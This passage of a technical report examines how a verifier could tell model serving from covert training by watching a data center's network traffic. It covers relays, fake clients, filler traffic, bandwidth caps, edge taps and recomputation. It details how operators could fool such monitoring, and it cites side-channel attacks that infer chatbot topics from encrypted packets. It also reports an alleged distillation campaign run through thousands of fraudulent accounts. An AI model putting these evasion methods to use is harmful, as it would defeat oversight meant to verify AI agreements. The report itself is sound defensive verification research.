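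But bursts often come from software rather than people. In the Alibaba traces, a role-playing model, which people mostly use through chatbots, showed no burstiness for a whole day. The largest general-purpose model was bursty on Monday and Tuesday and steady by Thursday, probably because some customers submit requests in batches. Burstiness stayed close to 1 or below for two reasoning models. Xiang and colleagues attribute this partly to conversations, in which people typically pause for around 100 seconds before they write again. A verifier who expected bursts from a genuine service would therefore be most suspicious of the services with the most human users.

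Batch work can remove nearly all the marks of real users. If a customer uploads 50,000 prompts in the evening and collects the answers in the morning, at the average lengths in the one-year trace (about 5,850 tokens in and 410 out per request), the data center receives a 1.2 GB file and returns an 82 MB file. At the facility edge, the job looks like two file transfers, even though the chips served a real customer.

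Agents distort the traffic in a different way. In the *TraceLab* recordings, each task a developer assigned led to almost nine model calls on average. Tool results, such as the output of a test run or a file search, triggered about 89 percent of the calls. Half of the tool runs finished within 0.3 seconds, whereas the median wait for a person was 1.4 minutes. The agents kept exchanging traffic at machine speed until they finished, which took longer than 44 minutes for 1 percent of the tasks.

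These developers still gave the agents their tasks, and sessions spent 92 percent of their open time waiting for the developers, so the traffic would probably still follow the working day. But an agent that receives a week of tasks at once, or starts on a schedule, can keep running at night. Nixon and colleagues found signs of such automation, including users who sent requests at regular intervals for weeks. About half of users' repeat requests to the same model came within 0.1 seconds of the previous one, too soon for anyone to have read an answer. Some of those "users" may be applications that pass on requests from many people, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the traffic people caused.

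If the use of agents and batch jobs continues to grow, traffic to honest services will look less and less like traffic from people. A verifier who sets thresholds from traces recorded in 2023 or 2024 would then raise more false alarms each year.

### The number of clients

A public service should have many clients, while a training run exchanges data with a few fixed sites. But a few clients can send much of a real service's traffic. For a small general-purpose model on Alibaba's cloud, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90 percent of the requests. DeepSeek-R1 on the same cloud had 25,913 clients, and the top ten sent half of the requests. Many of the largest clients are probably companies whose own applications have thousands of users, so a verifier at the data center would see each company as one busy connection rather than as thousands of users.

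Concentration of this kind makes a minimum number of clients a poor test. If a separate data center served only the small model's 29 largest clients, it would be providing a genuine service to fewer clients than some training jobs have machines. Conversely, one large company can generate traffic that looks like it comes from many separate clients. *LLM-Pilot* (2024) analyzes a platform that an organization ran for its own staff, with thousands of users and millions of requests. If the staff work in other buildings, their requests cross the facility's edge as customers' requests would, but this would not count as serving under an agreement about outside users.

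An observer can also count clients only if the addresses seen at the data center's edge are the clients' own. Relays, including the provider's servers at other sites, can replace millions of client addresses with a handful.

### The direction of traffic

Earlier estimates for chat differed on whether more data enters or leaves the data center. Recent traces make this even less certain, because prompts have grown much longer than answers. The platform in the one-year trace processed 14 input tokens for every output token, compared with 3.6 at DeepSeek. At the higher ratio, and with four bytes per prompt token, more data leaves than enters only if the service sends more than 57 bytes per output token.

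Programming tools are the most extreme case. *Auto-Scaling Heterogeneous Neural Processing Units for Energy and Cost-Efficient LLM Serving* (2026) gives averages of 2,556 input tokens and 23 output tokens per request for an Azure coding trace. Such a service would receive 10 kB and send 6 kB per request, even if every output token were sent with 250 bytes of overhead.

For the agents in *TraceLab*, whether more data enters or leaves the data center depends on where the conversation is stored, although the chips do the same work either way. An average model call read 154,000 tokens and wrote 523. If the developer's computer sends the full history with each call, 615 kB enters the data center and at most 131 kB leaves, in 250-byte packages. If the provider stores the history inside the data center, at most 26 kB has to enter, and outgoing traffic is five times as large as incoming.

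Traffic direction is more useful for spotting particular kinds of training traffic. Two flows of equal size that rise and fall together every ten seconds suggest an exchange of gradients, and a large flow in one direction between two sites suggests a copy of weights or data. Neither pattern fits a busy chat service, where outgoing traffic follows incoming traffic by several seconds. Rollouts for a trainer at another site also show this delay, because they too are answers to requests.

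### What an observer can recognize in encrypted answers

Security researchers have shown that packet sizes and timing can reveal much about a model's output. Encryption hides the text but adds only a constant number of bytes, so longer text produces a longer packet. If each packet contains one token, an eavesdropper can calculate the length of every token in an answer. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, used a language model to turn these sequences of lengths back into sentences. They accurately reconstructed 29 percent of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 55 percent.

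McDonald and Bar Or (*Whisper Leak*, 2025) tried to recognize a request's topic from encrypted traffic without reconstructing any text. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each version 100 times to 28 models, and mixed these requests with about 11,700 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted data and tested them on versions of the question left out of training. The best classifier scored at least 98 percent for 13 of the models on a measure that combines precision with the share of target questions found.

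Packet size was usually a stronger clue than timing. For Mistral's large model, the best classifier scored 100 percent from sizes alone and 64 percent from timing alone. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent about 18 tokens at a time, timing did slightly better than size. McDonald and Bar Or estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic, an eavesdropper could still find 5 to 20 percent of those conversations without a false alarm for 17 models, but they warn that this extrapolates far beyond their test data.

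These experiments suggest that streamed answers produce a distinctive traffic pattern, but they don't show how well a verifier could detect model serving. McDonald and Bar Or recorded only model answers, one connection at a time, and tried to infer what the answers were about. A verifier needs to separate model answers from backups, web pages and monitoring data. That may be easier, but a score on the first task doesn't measure accuracy on the second.

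### Privacy padding and grouped tokens

Providers changed their formats in response to both attacks. The network company Cloudflare adopted a defense that Weiss and colleagues had proposed, which adds a field of random length to each streamed token. OpenAI and Microsoft introduced similar padding after McDonald and Bar Or contacted them in 2025. Mistral added its own version in a parameter called "p" (Paganini, *AI chat privacy at risk*), and xAI also deployed countermeasures (The Hacker News, 2025).

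McDonald and Bar Or measured three defenses:

| Defense | Model tested | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini at Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Groups of five tokens | GPT-4o mini at OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Fake packets between real ones | GPT-4o mini at OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The researchers chose a model on which the defenses worked poorly. For most other models, grouping five tokens removed most of the risk. They also consider Microsoft's padding sufficient in practice against the attacks known at the time.

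The defenses affect a verifier differently from an eavesdropper. Random padding obscures the length of each token, but the service still sends one package per token, so someone watching a single connection could still count the tokens and see their timing. Sending tokens in groups hides more of the pattern. Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens at a time, so a 500-token answer would arrive in around nine packages and be hard to distinguish from an ordinary web page loading in parts.

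Fake packets create the most trouble for a byte count. They typically raised traffic to two or three times its original volume, so a verifier who didn't know about them would overestimate the number of chips the traffic explains by the same factor. Protecting users' privacy would also give an operator a legitimate reason to send large amounts of data that contain no answer.

### Thousands of connections on one link

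A link at the edge of a data center carries all of these connections at once. The 32,000 GPUs in the earlier example would deliver about 34 million tokens per second at DeepSeek's average rate. If each user receives 50 tokens per second, the service would be generating nearly 700,000 answers at once. If it sent each token separately, tokens would leave about 30 nanoseconds apart.

As long as the address and port number on each packet are visible, equipment at the edge can sort the packets into connections and examine each one. It can then measure the number of clients, how promptly replies begin and how steadily they stream. If the operator sends everything through one encrypted tunnel, the packets of 700,000 answers form a single dense flow, and the equipment can no longer count the connections or measure the timing of any one answer. It may still be able to measure the distribution of packet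 sizes, but only if the tunnel encrypts each packet separately and adds no padding of its own.

Most bursts also disappear. At 410 tokens per answer, the service handles about 83,000 requests per second. If requests arrive independently, the number per second typically varies by 1/√83,000, or 0.35 percent. Only events that affect many requests together, such as a very large batch or a sudden rush of users, would cause larger variation.

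Merging connections from one region preserves slower patterns, such as the daily cycle, and the total traffic in each direction. A verifier can also test whether outgoing traffic follows changes in incoming traffic after a few seconds. This delay would be evidence that the chips are answering requests from outside, but it would look the same whether those requests came from customers, employees in another building or a trainer collecting rollouts.

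Some monitoring designs would erase part of this evidence. The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose for the edge rewrites port numbers and packet timing, because an operator could use either to send out hidden messages. A verifier who also wanted to study outgoing traffic patterns would have to record them on the server side of the device, before it rewrites them.

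## Relays and fake clients

An operator who knows how a verifier interprets traffic has a reason to change it, and the direction of the change depends on the agreement. If the agreement limits training, an operator hiding a training run wants the data center to look busy with users. If it limits serving, for example by allowing the wide release of a model only after safety tests, an operator who serves users anyway wants the data center to look idle. An operator subject to both limits has less room to cheat, because extra traffic that hides training also makes the operator appear to serve more than the agreement allows.

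Looking idle is harder than looking busy, because an operator can add bytes up to the capacity of its links but can't send users less than the text they asked for. At DeepSeek's average rate, 100,000 busy GPUs would send about 3.4 Gb/s even in plain text. Compression would reduce this, and the operator could pass off the rest as backups or monitoring data. But a verifier who suspects the operator of running a forbidden public service can try to buy access. That doesn't work for a service closed to the public, such as one that a government runs for its own staff.

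### Relays

A relay is any machine between the user and the data center that passes traffic on. *Can you trust the X-Client-IP header*, a guide from the web hosting company Upsun, explains that each relay ends the incoming connection and opens a new one under its own address. The server at the end of the chain therefore receives only the last relay's address.

Most relays have an innocent purpose. Cloudflare stands between many websites and their visitors. According to its *Default HTTP Privacy*, Cloudflare normally decrypts a visitor's request at whichever of its data centers the visitor connects to, checks it for attacks, and forwards it to the website's own server only if Cloudflare has no stored copy of the answer. Google Cloud's global load balancers, which spread requests over many servers, also replace the visitor's address, as F5's *Solving for true-source IP with global load balancers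 in Google Cloud* notes. AI providers have similar arrangements. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the "outside world" that a data center communicates with includes the provider's own network sites.

Relays make clients hard to count even at an honest facility. The service on 32,000 GPUs described earlier would have nearly 700,000 answers in progress at once. If those answers all passed through, say, 40 edge sites, a verifier at the data center would see only about 40 addresses, all belonging to the company. It would see much the same addresses for a training job that exchanges data with 40 other sites.

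A relay can pass along the user's original address in a header, a short note attached to the request. On its help page *Web Hosting*, UW–Madison asks customers who use a relay service to supply this header and a list of the relays its servers should trust. The university has little reason to doubt those relays, but a verifier has reason to doubt a data center's relays, because the operator owns or hires them and could write any address into the header. Finding many addresses in the headers is therefore little evidence of honesty, but finding few addresses is no evidence of cheating, since many users can share a relay.

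Relays also hide where the answers end up. An edge site may send an answer to a customer's phone or to the company's own research cluster, and the traffic at the data center looks the same either way. To tell the difference, a verifier needs to know how much data the edge site passes on to the public. The telecom carriers that connect the site to the Internet could measure that amount independently.

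The verifier would have to allow for changes in format when comparing the counts. If the data center sends 24 bytes per token and the edge site repackages each token into 250 bytes, the site should send users about ten times as much data as it receives. If it sends users only as much as it receives, around 90 percent of the tokens have gone elsewhere.

A large company may send video and search results through the same edge sites as its AI traffic, which would make the AI traffic hard to pick out in carriers' counts. A state under suspicion may also control its own carriers. The counts would be more trustworthy for a service with many users abroad, because its answers travel over foreign networks. There don't appear to be published trials of using such counts to verify AI use.

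Test purchases can help show whether a particular data center belongs to a public service. If requests to the service on 32,000 GPUs arrive independently, the number per second typically varies by about 290. A verifier could send 1,000 extra requests in each of 20 secretly chosen seconds and look for a matching rise at the facility edge. At $2 per million tokens, the price nacicankaya uses, answers of average length would cost the verifier about $16. Real traffic comes in larger bursts, so the verifier would probably need more repetitions. The verifier would also need to know which data center should handle the requests and have equipment that can count them individually, which an encrypted tunnel prevents.

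A verifier can still make a comparison with explained compute, the number of chips that could have produced the observed traffic, when the traffic passes through relays. The bytes still cross the data center's edge, so a verifier who knows their format can calculate this number without identifying any clients.

Extending the checks to edge sites would be expensive for operators and would reduce users' privacy. The estimate that monitoring costs less than 0.01 percent as much as the data center covers only the data center's own links. Edge sites are numerous, often abroad, and sometimes owned by another company. They also handle both users' addresses and their readable messages. Total byte counts reveal almost nothing about individuals, but a list of addresses would show who used the service and when.

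### Traffic with no inference behind it

Sending data costs far less than the computation that normally produces it. The pod of 256 GPUs in nacicankaya's estimate costs about $10 million, but a cheap 10 Gb/s network card could carry its 0.77 Gb/s of outgoing traffic. That traffic adds up to 8.3 TB a day, and sending the same amount of meaningless data would cost $415 a day at an assumed price of five cents per gigabyte. nacicankaya puts the pod's revenue at $100,000 a day, although the 385,000 tokens per second in the same analysis would bring in only about $67,000.

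An operator could therefore serve real users on 10,000 of 100,000 GPUs, train on the rest, and add enough filler data to make all of them appear to be serving. At 2,000 tokens per second per GPU and 200 bytes per token, the filler for the 90,000 training GPUs would come to 288 Gb/s. Cankaya and colleagues cite a Google system in which one ordinary server handled 37 Gb/s, so about eight such servers could handle the filler without slowing any of the GPUs.

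Because an operator can add filler, having enough traffic to explain the data center's compute is no longer evidence for the operator's claim, though a shortfall still counts against it.

The contents of the traffic are harder to fake. nacicankaya argues that everything leaving a data center should follow from what came in and from the declared state of its machines. Recomputation, or rerunning a sampled request on trusted hardware, would show that no model produced the filler. A verifier who can see only encrypted traffic needs other evidence, since encrypted filler looks like encrypted text.

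One alternative is to check the operator's revenue. At $2 per million output tokens and DeepSeek's average output per GPU, 100,000 GPUs serving users would earn $18.5 million a day, whereas 10,000 would earn $1.85 million. The operator would have to explain a gap in its accounts of more than $16 million a day, or about $6 billion a year. Banks, tax authorities and auditors could compare the reported revenue with actual payments.

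Low revenue is weak evidence of cheating, however, because many honest services have free users, flat monthly fees or large discounts. The operator could also invent paying customers and send them the money for their bills. The payments would return to the operator, so it would lose only fees and taxes, but it would risk someone noticing the circular payments. The revenue check is therefore strongest where the operator doesn't control the banks. An honest operator would have to do little more than pay for an audit and disclose some business secrets, and revenue totals don't identify users.

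Test purchases show that a service exists, but not how large it is. A thousand answers of 500 tokens each would cost about $1 at the same price. The purchases would mainly be useful for measuring how many bytes the service sends for a given amount of text, which is one of the most uncertain numbers in the explained-compute calculation. The verifier would know how much text it received and could compare that with the bytes at the edge, if it could pick out its own connections. The requests are the verifier's own, so they expose nobody else's data. However, an operator who recognized the test accounts could package their answers differently.

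A larger purchase could test the claim that unexplained chips are idle. Occupying 10,000 GPUs for an hour at DeepSeek's average rate would take 38.5 billion tokens, which would cost $77,000. If the chips were secretly being used for training, the operator would have to interrupt the run or turn down the order. Honest providers also limit how much a new customer can buy, so the agreement would have to require them to accept such orders.

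Carriers' counts could show where the filler goes. Real users connect through many home, office and mobile networks, so filler that all went to a few rented servers would look suspicious. However, an honest provider's traffic would look suspicious too if its customers ran their applications in the cloud.

An operator could disguise a data center by routing another data center's answers through it. Real customers would pay for the answers, test purchases would succeed, and recomputation would confirm that a model produced them. But each answer has to enter the disguised data center before it leaves, so incoming traffic would be about as large as outgoing traffic. The operator also can't use the same answers to explain the chips at both sites, so a verifier who adds up the traffic and sales of all the operator's data centers would find the double counting.

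### Clients the operator controls

Controlled clients are apparent users whom the operator runs or pays. They send real requests and receive real answers. They are a poor cover for a large pretraining run because the chips that answer them can't train at the same time. An operator that uses them to make 90,000 GPUs look busy has to use those GPUs to answer requests, giving up about $17 million a day in answers it could have sold.

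Explained compute is still useful here, but the verifier has to add up the traffic over whole days, because chips can alternate between answering requests and training. The verifier also needs to know which model produced the answers, because a small model produces more text per chip than a large one. Otherwise, the traffic from a few chips running a small model could appear to account for many more chips running a large one.

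The greater concern is that the operator may use the answers for training, either as synthetic data for its next model or as rollouts for a trainer in another building. If the agreement forbids reinforcement learning or producing training data, the operator can use clients it controls to disguise that work as serving customers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude as training data. The accusation comes from a competitor that also supports export controls on AI chips. If it is correct, the readings from a meter at the edge of Anthropic's data centers would have been the same for these exchanges as for ordinary serving, although the answers were training data.

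Anthropic's evidence included shared payment methods and coordinated request patterns among accounts attributed to DeepSeek. Details attached to other requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its public product plans. Anthropic also received information from other companies that had seen the same activity on their platforms.

The text of the requests also provided clues. A prompt that could look harmless on its own looked suspicious when hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on it. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed such requests with those of unrelated customers, so an investigator can't always classify a client as entirely real or entirely fake.

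The operation was large for a fraud, but 100,000 GPUs could produce its 16 million answers in about a minute if each had 410 tokens, the average on the platform in the one-year trace. To keep a whole data center busy, fake clients would have to send far more requests than the ones Anthropic found did. There wouldn't need to be more of them, since a handful of large customers send most of the requests at some honest services.

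Anthropic also had an advantage that a verifier would lack, because it held the account records and wanted to find the fake customers. An operator that creates fake customers can fabricate their records too. The verifier would need records from outside the company, such as bank statements, tax filings and the customers' own books, or would have to ask the customers what they do with the answers.

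Checking every customer is unnecessary. If the verifier picks customers at random, with a greater chance of picking those that use more of the service, the probability of exposing at least one controlled client is

1 − (1 − sq)^k

where s is the share of use that comes from controlled clients, q is the chance that an investigation exposes such a client, and k is the number of customers investigated. If half of all use is fake and an investigation exposes one controlled client in five, investigating 30 customers gives a 96 percent chance of exposing at least one. But if an investigation wrongly implicates 3 percent of honest customers, 30 investigations at an honest data center have a 60 percent chance of producing at least one false result. One suspicious customer is therefore a reason to look further, not proof. The formula also assumes that the investigations succeed or fail independently.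 If all the clients use the same good disguise, every investigation may fail for the same reason.

Test purchases don't expose controlled clients, because the verifier gets a real answer whether or not other customers are fake. Carriers can show that answers reached an outside company, but not who controls it. Employees may know more. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programs and staff interviews among their layers of verification, and note that both depend on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are, and how well they lie. Inventing billions of dollars' worth of customers would probably require help from sales and finance staff as well as engineers, any of whom could reveal the scheme.

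These checks pose the greatest risk to privacy. A foreign inspector could learn which companies, journalists or government offices use a model, and perhaps what they use it for. According to nacicankaya, most AI providers that emphasize privacy protect customers by keeping no logs and erasing data immediately, which would conflict with a duty to keep detailed records. An auditor accepted by both sides could examine the records and report only whether they are consistent, which would fit Baker and colleagues' emphasis on protecting sensitive information. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists privacy-preserving workload classification and classification that withstands deliberate deception as unsolved problems.

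### Error rates from web and advertising fraud

The best measurements of how well investigators detect fake users come from the web. Advertisers pay website owners for each view of an ad, so some owners buy visits from bots, programs that imitate people. The same owners may install a bot detector to reassure the advertisers. They are like a data center operator that hires its own clients and invites inspectors to look at the traffic.

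In *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) bought visits from 20 sellers who advertised realistic traffic. They gave each seller a different secret web address and recorded only visits to those addresses, so they knew that all 507,080 requests came from the bots they had paid for. They then checked how many of the requests two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD, identified as bots.

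DataDome missed 45 percent of the requests and BotD missed 53 percent, although the companies advertised accuracies of 99 and 99.5 percent. The study added rules that looked for contradictions in each browser's reported details, such as combinations of hardware and software that don't exist on real devices. These rules caught almost half of the requests that each detector had missed, but also flagged 3.2 percent of the traffic from real users.

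In *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* (March 2025), the advertising analysis company Adalytics examined a different detector, made by the verification company Integral Ad Science. Adalytics used years of recorded visits by bots that archive or inspect websites. The detector labeled many of these bots as people, although they weren't built to commit fraud and some openly identified themselves.

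| Detector | Traffic tested | Share of bots missed |
|---|---|---|
| DataDome | Purchased bot visits | 45% |
| DataDome with the added rules | Purchased bot visits | 23% |
| BotD | Purchased bot visits | 53% |
| BotD with the added rules | Purchased bot visits | 29% |
| Integral Ad Science | Bots that identified themselves | 17% |
| Integral Ad Science | Bots that did not identify themselves | 77% |

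The last two rows are disputed. DoubleVerify, a verification company that Adalytics also criticized, called the report inaccurate and misleading in its *Response to Adalytics’ March 28 GIVT Report*. It also accused Adalytics of promoting its own services and of confusing bot detection with blocking bots before an ad sale. Adalytics warns against drawing conclusions about the scale of the problem or about anyone's intent. But the industry sources interviewed for AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics* agreed that bots of this kind are among the easiest to recognize, because they don't disguise themselves.

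Detection also doesn't help if nobody acts on it. Adalytics found cases in which the tool correctly identified a bot and the bot received an ad anyway. Some advertisers needed detailed records of each ad to discover that they had paid for ads shown to identified bots, and other advertisers don't get those records. A verifier who receives only an operator's summary of its customers would be in the same position as the advertisers without records.

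These error rates don't carry over directly to AI services. The web detectors examine details of the visitor's browser, such as its fonts and the number of processor cores, which a verifier at the edge of a data center usually can't see. Also, many genuine AI customers are programs that have no browser, so a verifier who recognizes that a client is automated learns little about whether the operator controls it.

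In other ways, a verifier has an easier task. DataDome advertises decisions within two milliseconds, while a verifier could spend months tracing payments. The web detectors also have to judge each visit, whereas a verifier needs only a rough estimate of how much of the traffic is fake. If a detector flags a share f of all traffic, including a share d of the fake traffic and a share b of the real traffic, then

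fake share = (f − b) ÷ (d − b)

The added rules flagged 48 percent of the bot requests that DataDome had missed and 3.2 percent of real traffic. If half of a data center's traffic were fake, a detector with the same error rates would flag about 26 percent of the total, and the formula would correctly give 50 percent. But if the operator's fakes were so good that the detector flagged only 10 percent of them, it would flag 6.6 percent of the total. A verifier who still assumed a 48 percent detection rate would estimate that only 8 percent of the traffic was fake.

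A verifier could measure its error rates as Venugopalan and colleagues did, by hiring fake clients at a cooperating data center and counting how many it catches. The result would apply only to clients similar to the ones it hired. In the web experiment, the share of requests DataDome missed ranged from 3 to 97 percent, depending on who sold the traffic.

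## Bandwidth caps, traffic records and recomputation

A verifier that only observes traffic has to guess what caused it, and an operator can add filler traffic to mislead it. Two stronger measures on the same network links reduce this problem. The verifier can limit how much data a group of chips may exchange with the outside, leaving enough to answer users but too little to train a large model together with other groups. It can also record all traffic entering or leaving the facility and later rerun some of the requests to check whether they produce the recorded answers.

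### How a bandwidth cap works

Under a bandwidth cap, the verifier no longer treats heavy traffic as proof of serving, and filler traffic only uses up the operator's allowance. The verifier just needs to know that the cap is too low for chips in different pods to train one model, so it doesn't have to infer the workload from the traffic.

In an example by Scher and Thiergart, 128 chips have fast links to each other but an outside connection just wide enough for text. Pods that serve users can work alone, since only copies of a model that train together exchange gradients. For DeepSeek-R1, the earlier estimates by Sarbakysh and Moskvin are 1.4 MB per second for serving on 72 GPUs and about 270 GB per second, counting both directions, for exchanging gradients every ten seconds. A cap can be set anywhere between these two rates, which differ by a factor of almost 200,000.

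The pods also have to be small, because a cap does not limit training inside a pod. A run of 10^26 operations, estimated earlier at 5.4 million GPU-days on H100s, would take 128 of those chips about 115 years. A pod of 9,000 similar chips could finish it in 20 months.

Scher and Thiergart expect that a cap would require physical access, continued monitoring and only minor changes to existing technology, but no access to the operator's code. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight treaty proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that five included limits on bandwidth or latency and three included rerunning declared work.

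### A test on four GPUs

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a bandwidth cap on the four-GPU cluster described earlier, whose two servers shared a 100 Gb/s link. A small program on each server counted the bytes on that link and sent the totals to a database, which raised an alarm when the totals passed a threshold.

| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two language models | 2 to 3 GB/s |
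| Low-communication training (DiLoCo) | Almost none, with spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Answering text requests | About 10 kB/s |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |

The proposed limit of 1 MB per second separates the training runs from the rest. The monitor also detected the DiLoCo run, even though that run synchronized only once every 500 steps.

The same limit could work as an alarm or as a physical restriction. As a restriction, it would have stretched the ordinary run, which moved more than 10 TB, from about an hour to nearly four months. The DiLoCo run moved about 100 GB, which would take a little over a day. A cap therefore slows an operator who synchronizes rarely far less than one who trains in the usual way. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test longer intervals between synchronizations, so it is unclear how much less often an operator could synchronize before the model's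 performance dropped.

The prototype's biggest weakness is that the operator runs the monitoring software on its own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable" and suggest it as a voluntary measure within one country, not as a check between hostile states. The software also took a reading only every 15 seconds, so an operator could time its exchanges to fall between readings. A second alarm, for more than 2 GB in an hour, would limit this, but an image service running at its peak for an hour would also set it off.

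The test is also a poor guide to the right limit for a large service, because the text model ran on a single server and the link carried little besides requests and answers. DeepSeek spreads one copy of its model over 18 servers while decoding, and a tight cap between those servers would stop the service. The cap has to apply to traffic in and out of the whole group, and rise with the group's size. Even at two bytes per token, 72 busy GPUs would exceed 1 MB per second by the estimate above. If they sent each token in its own package, they would need about 27 MB per second at the throughput nacicankaya assumes.

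A bandwidth cap also makes loading a model slow. At 1 MB per second, a 6 TB model would take 69 days to arrive. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts above the cap, or sending the weights through a server that the verifier trusts and that checks them first.

### Lucid Computing's design

The untested design by Lucid Computing, whose AI-generated traffic estimates appeared earlier, combines a looser cap with other restrictions. Each pod is a rack of 72 GPUs that may transfer up to 1 Gb/s (125 MB per second) in each direction, averaged over a minute. That is more than four times what the rack would send if it packaged each token separately, so an honest operator would rarely notice the cap.

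The second restriction is a router that sends each incoming request to a randomly chosen pod. Pods can't contact each other directly. If a model is too large for one pod and an operator splits it across several, each pod has to pass intermediate results to the pod that holds the next part. The router would send most of these results to the wrong pod.

Lucid's target is a covert version of its reference run, for the 60-trillion-parameter model with a 480 TB checkpoint. A pod has 30.5 TB of fast memory, so the model has to occupy at least 16 pods. The slowdown is then at least

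slowdown = tokens per second without the cap × bytes per token between pods ÷ (share of deliveries that reach a useful pod × cap)

Without the cap, a pod would process 12,000 tokens per second. Each token crosses a boundary between pods 30 times, 15 in the forward pass and 15 in the backward pass, and each crossing transfers 32 kB, for a total of about 1 MB. The cap alone therefore slows training by a factor of 94. Since only one delivery in 16 reaches a pod that can use it, the factor rises to about 1,500. If the operator compresses the data fourfold, the factor falls to about 370, which Lucid rounds down to 350 for its headline claim.

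These figures depend on details that an operator would try to change. A cap of 10 Gb/s would divide each of them by ten. An operator that could assign pods to routers could put all the pods with the same part of the model behind one router, and the slowdown might drop to about 25. Lucid therefore proposes that an auditor assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly.

The calculation also covers only models too large for one pod. A pod's 13.5 TB of GPU memory can hold the data structures needed to train a model with about 1.7 trillion parameters. Many pods could each train a full copy and occasionally average their changes. At half a byte per parameter, sending those changes under the cap would take a little under two hours, not much longer than the 5,000-second interval considered earlier for DiLoCo. Random routing would add little, because every pod needs the same update.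 Lucid excludes models of this size from its claims but says the cap would still prevent efficient training across pods. That claim looks doubtful if low-communication training works at that scale.

Lucid's cap also leaves a gap for reinforcement learning. Fireworks AI reported weight updates averaging 20.3 GiB for a trillion-parameter checkpoint, and a pod could receive an update of that size in about three minutes under the cap. Capped pods could generate rollouts for a trainer that runs elsewhere or fits into a single pod. Under a limit of 1 MB per second, each update would take six hours.

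Developers would also have to change how their services work. A model inside a pod could no longer open a web page or run a program itself. It would send out a description of the action, software outside the pod would carry it out, and the result would come back as a new request. Lucid expects this change to be easy for plain text generation and disruptive for research that involves debugging or custom software. Lucid plans to build a prototype and have others attack it at a partner's cluster.

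### Limits that protect model weights

Restricting outgoing data also helps AI companies protect model weights from theft. The weights of a frontier model fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, so a thief who has broken into a data center still needs time to copy them out. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Greenblatt proposed limits on outgoing bandwidth for this purpose in 2024 and that Anthropic includes them in its ASL-3 security measures.

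A bandwidth cap designed to block training is too loose to prevent theft of a model. At 125 MB per second, one pod could send out a 6 TB model in 13 hours, and 100 pods together could do it in eight minutes. A limit meant to prevent theft has to apply to the whole facility and stay close to the amount of data users receive.

A compact streaming format helps with security as well as verification. At DeepSeek's average rate, 32,000 GPUs send out about 137 MB per second in plain text, and a thief who used the entire allowance would need 12 hours to copy the model. If the service sends 250 bytes per token, the allowance is 62 times larger and the theft would take 12 minutes.

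The two purposes also support each other more broadly. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to keep a model's weights inside a data center and monitor that data center closely, because a verifier who wants to oversee every use of a model has to know where all its copies are.

### Recording everything that crosses the edge

A network tap copies or fingerprints the traffic on a link. In the procedure that nacicankaya describes, the operator first declares how it uses its chips. Taps at the facility edge then hash and timestamp each piece of traffic and send only the hash to the verifier, while the operator keeps the original data. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the operator has to produce the matching data.

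The operator can't substitute other data at that point, because the hash wouldn't match. It therefore has to commit to an account of its traffic before it knows which parts the verifier will check.

Cankaya and colleagues call their edge device, described earlier, the Secure Gateway Device. Besides rewriting port numbers and packet timing, it hashes the contents of all traffic between the chips and the outside.

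The operator has reason to worry that the device might send the operator's secrets to the verifier, and the verifier has reason to worry that the operator might tamper with the hashes. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical fibers so that each side receives a copy of what the other's components send. The operator can recalculate every hash and confirm that nothing else is leaving. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither can choose the result. The design doesn't require any single processor that both sides trust.

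Taps at the edge are cheap. An estimate by nacicankaya, which covers materials only, puts the cost of 300 optical transceivers and 150 programmable chips at $885,000, just under 0.01 percent of the roughly $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data center. That hardware would handle 100 times the expected traffic of 200,000 GPUs. Storing the traffic costs more. At the upper bound of 40 GB per second, traffic from 100,000 GPUs would add up to about 1.3 exabytes (1.3 million TB) a year. The bare drives would cost around 23 million euros at the price Cankaya and colleagues quote, roughly 0.6 percent of the price of the GPU pods. Packing ten tokens together would reduce this by a factor of about eight.

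*Network Traffic Hashing*, by the engineering company Amodo Design, reports bench tests of the hashing at 400 Gb/s, several times the speed of a typical edge link. A server with 32 processor cores kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or longer (about 33 million packets per second at 1,500 bytes), but fell behind at 512 bytes. A network card with its own processor reached only 162 Gb/s.

Streamed tokens are harder to process because they travel in short packets. If 100,000 GPUs each send 2,000 tokens per second in separate packets, the taps have to process 200 million packets per second, which might take six or more such servers. That is manageable at the edge, but Amodo Design doubts that it would be acceptable on the 10,000 or more links inside a large cluster, where it expects purpose-built chips to be necessary.

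The complete device doesn't exist yet. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of it in software at 39 megabits per second, far below the speed of a real link, and expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Other researchers have built similar packet filters that run at 100 gigabits per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention physical tap prototypes by Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo Design in 2026, and say Amodo Design has also tested bandwidth limits on individual server trays.

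### Rerunning a sample of the answers

Once the operator provides the data for a chosen hash, a separate cluster runs the recorded prompt through the declared model. If the output matches the recorded answer, the model did produce that answer.

The verifier needs to rerun only a small sample. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

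1 − (1 − p)^k

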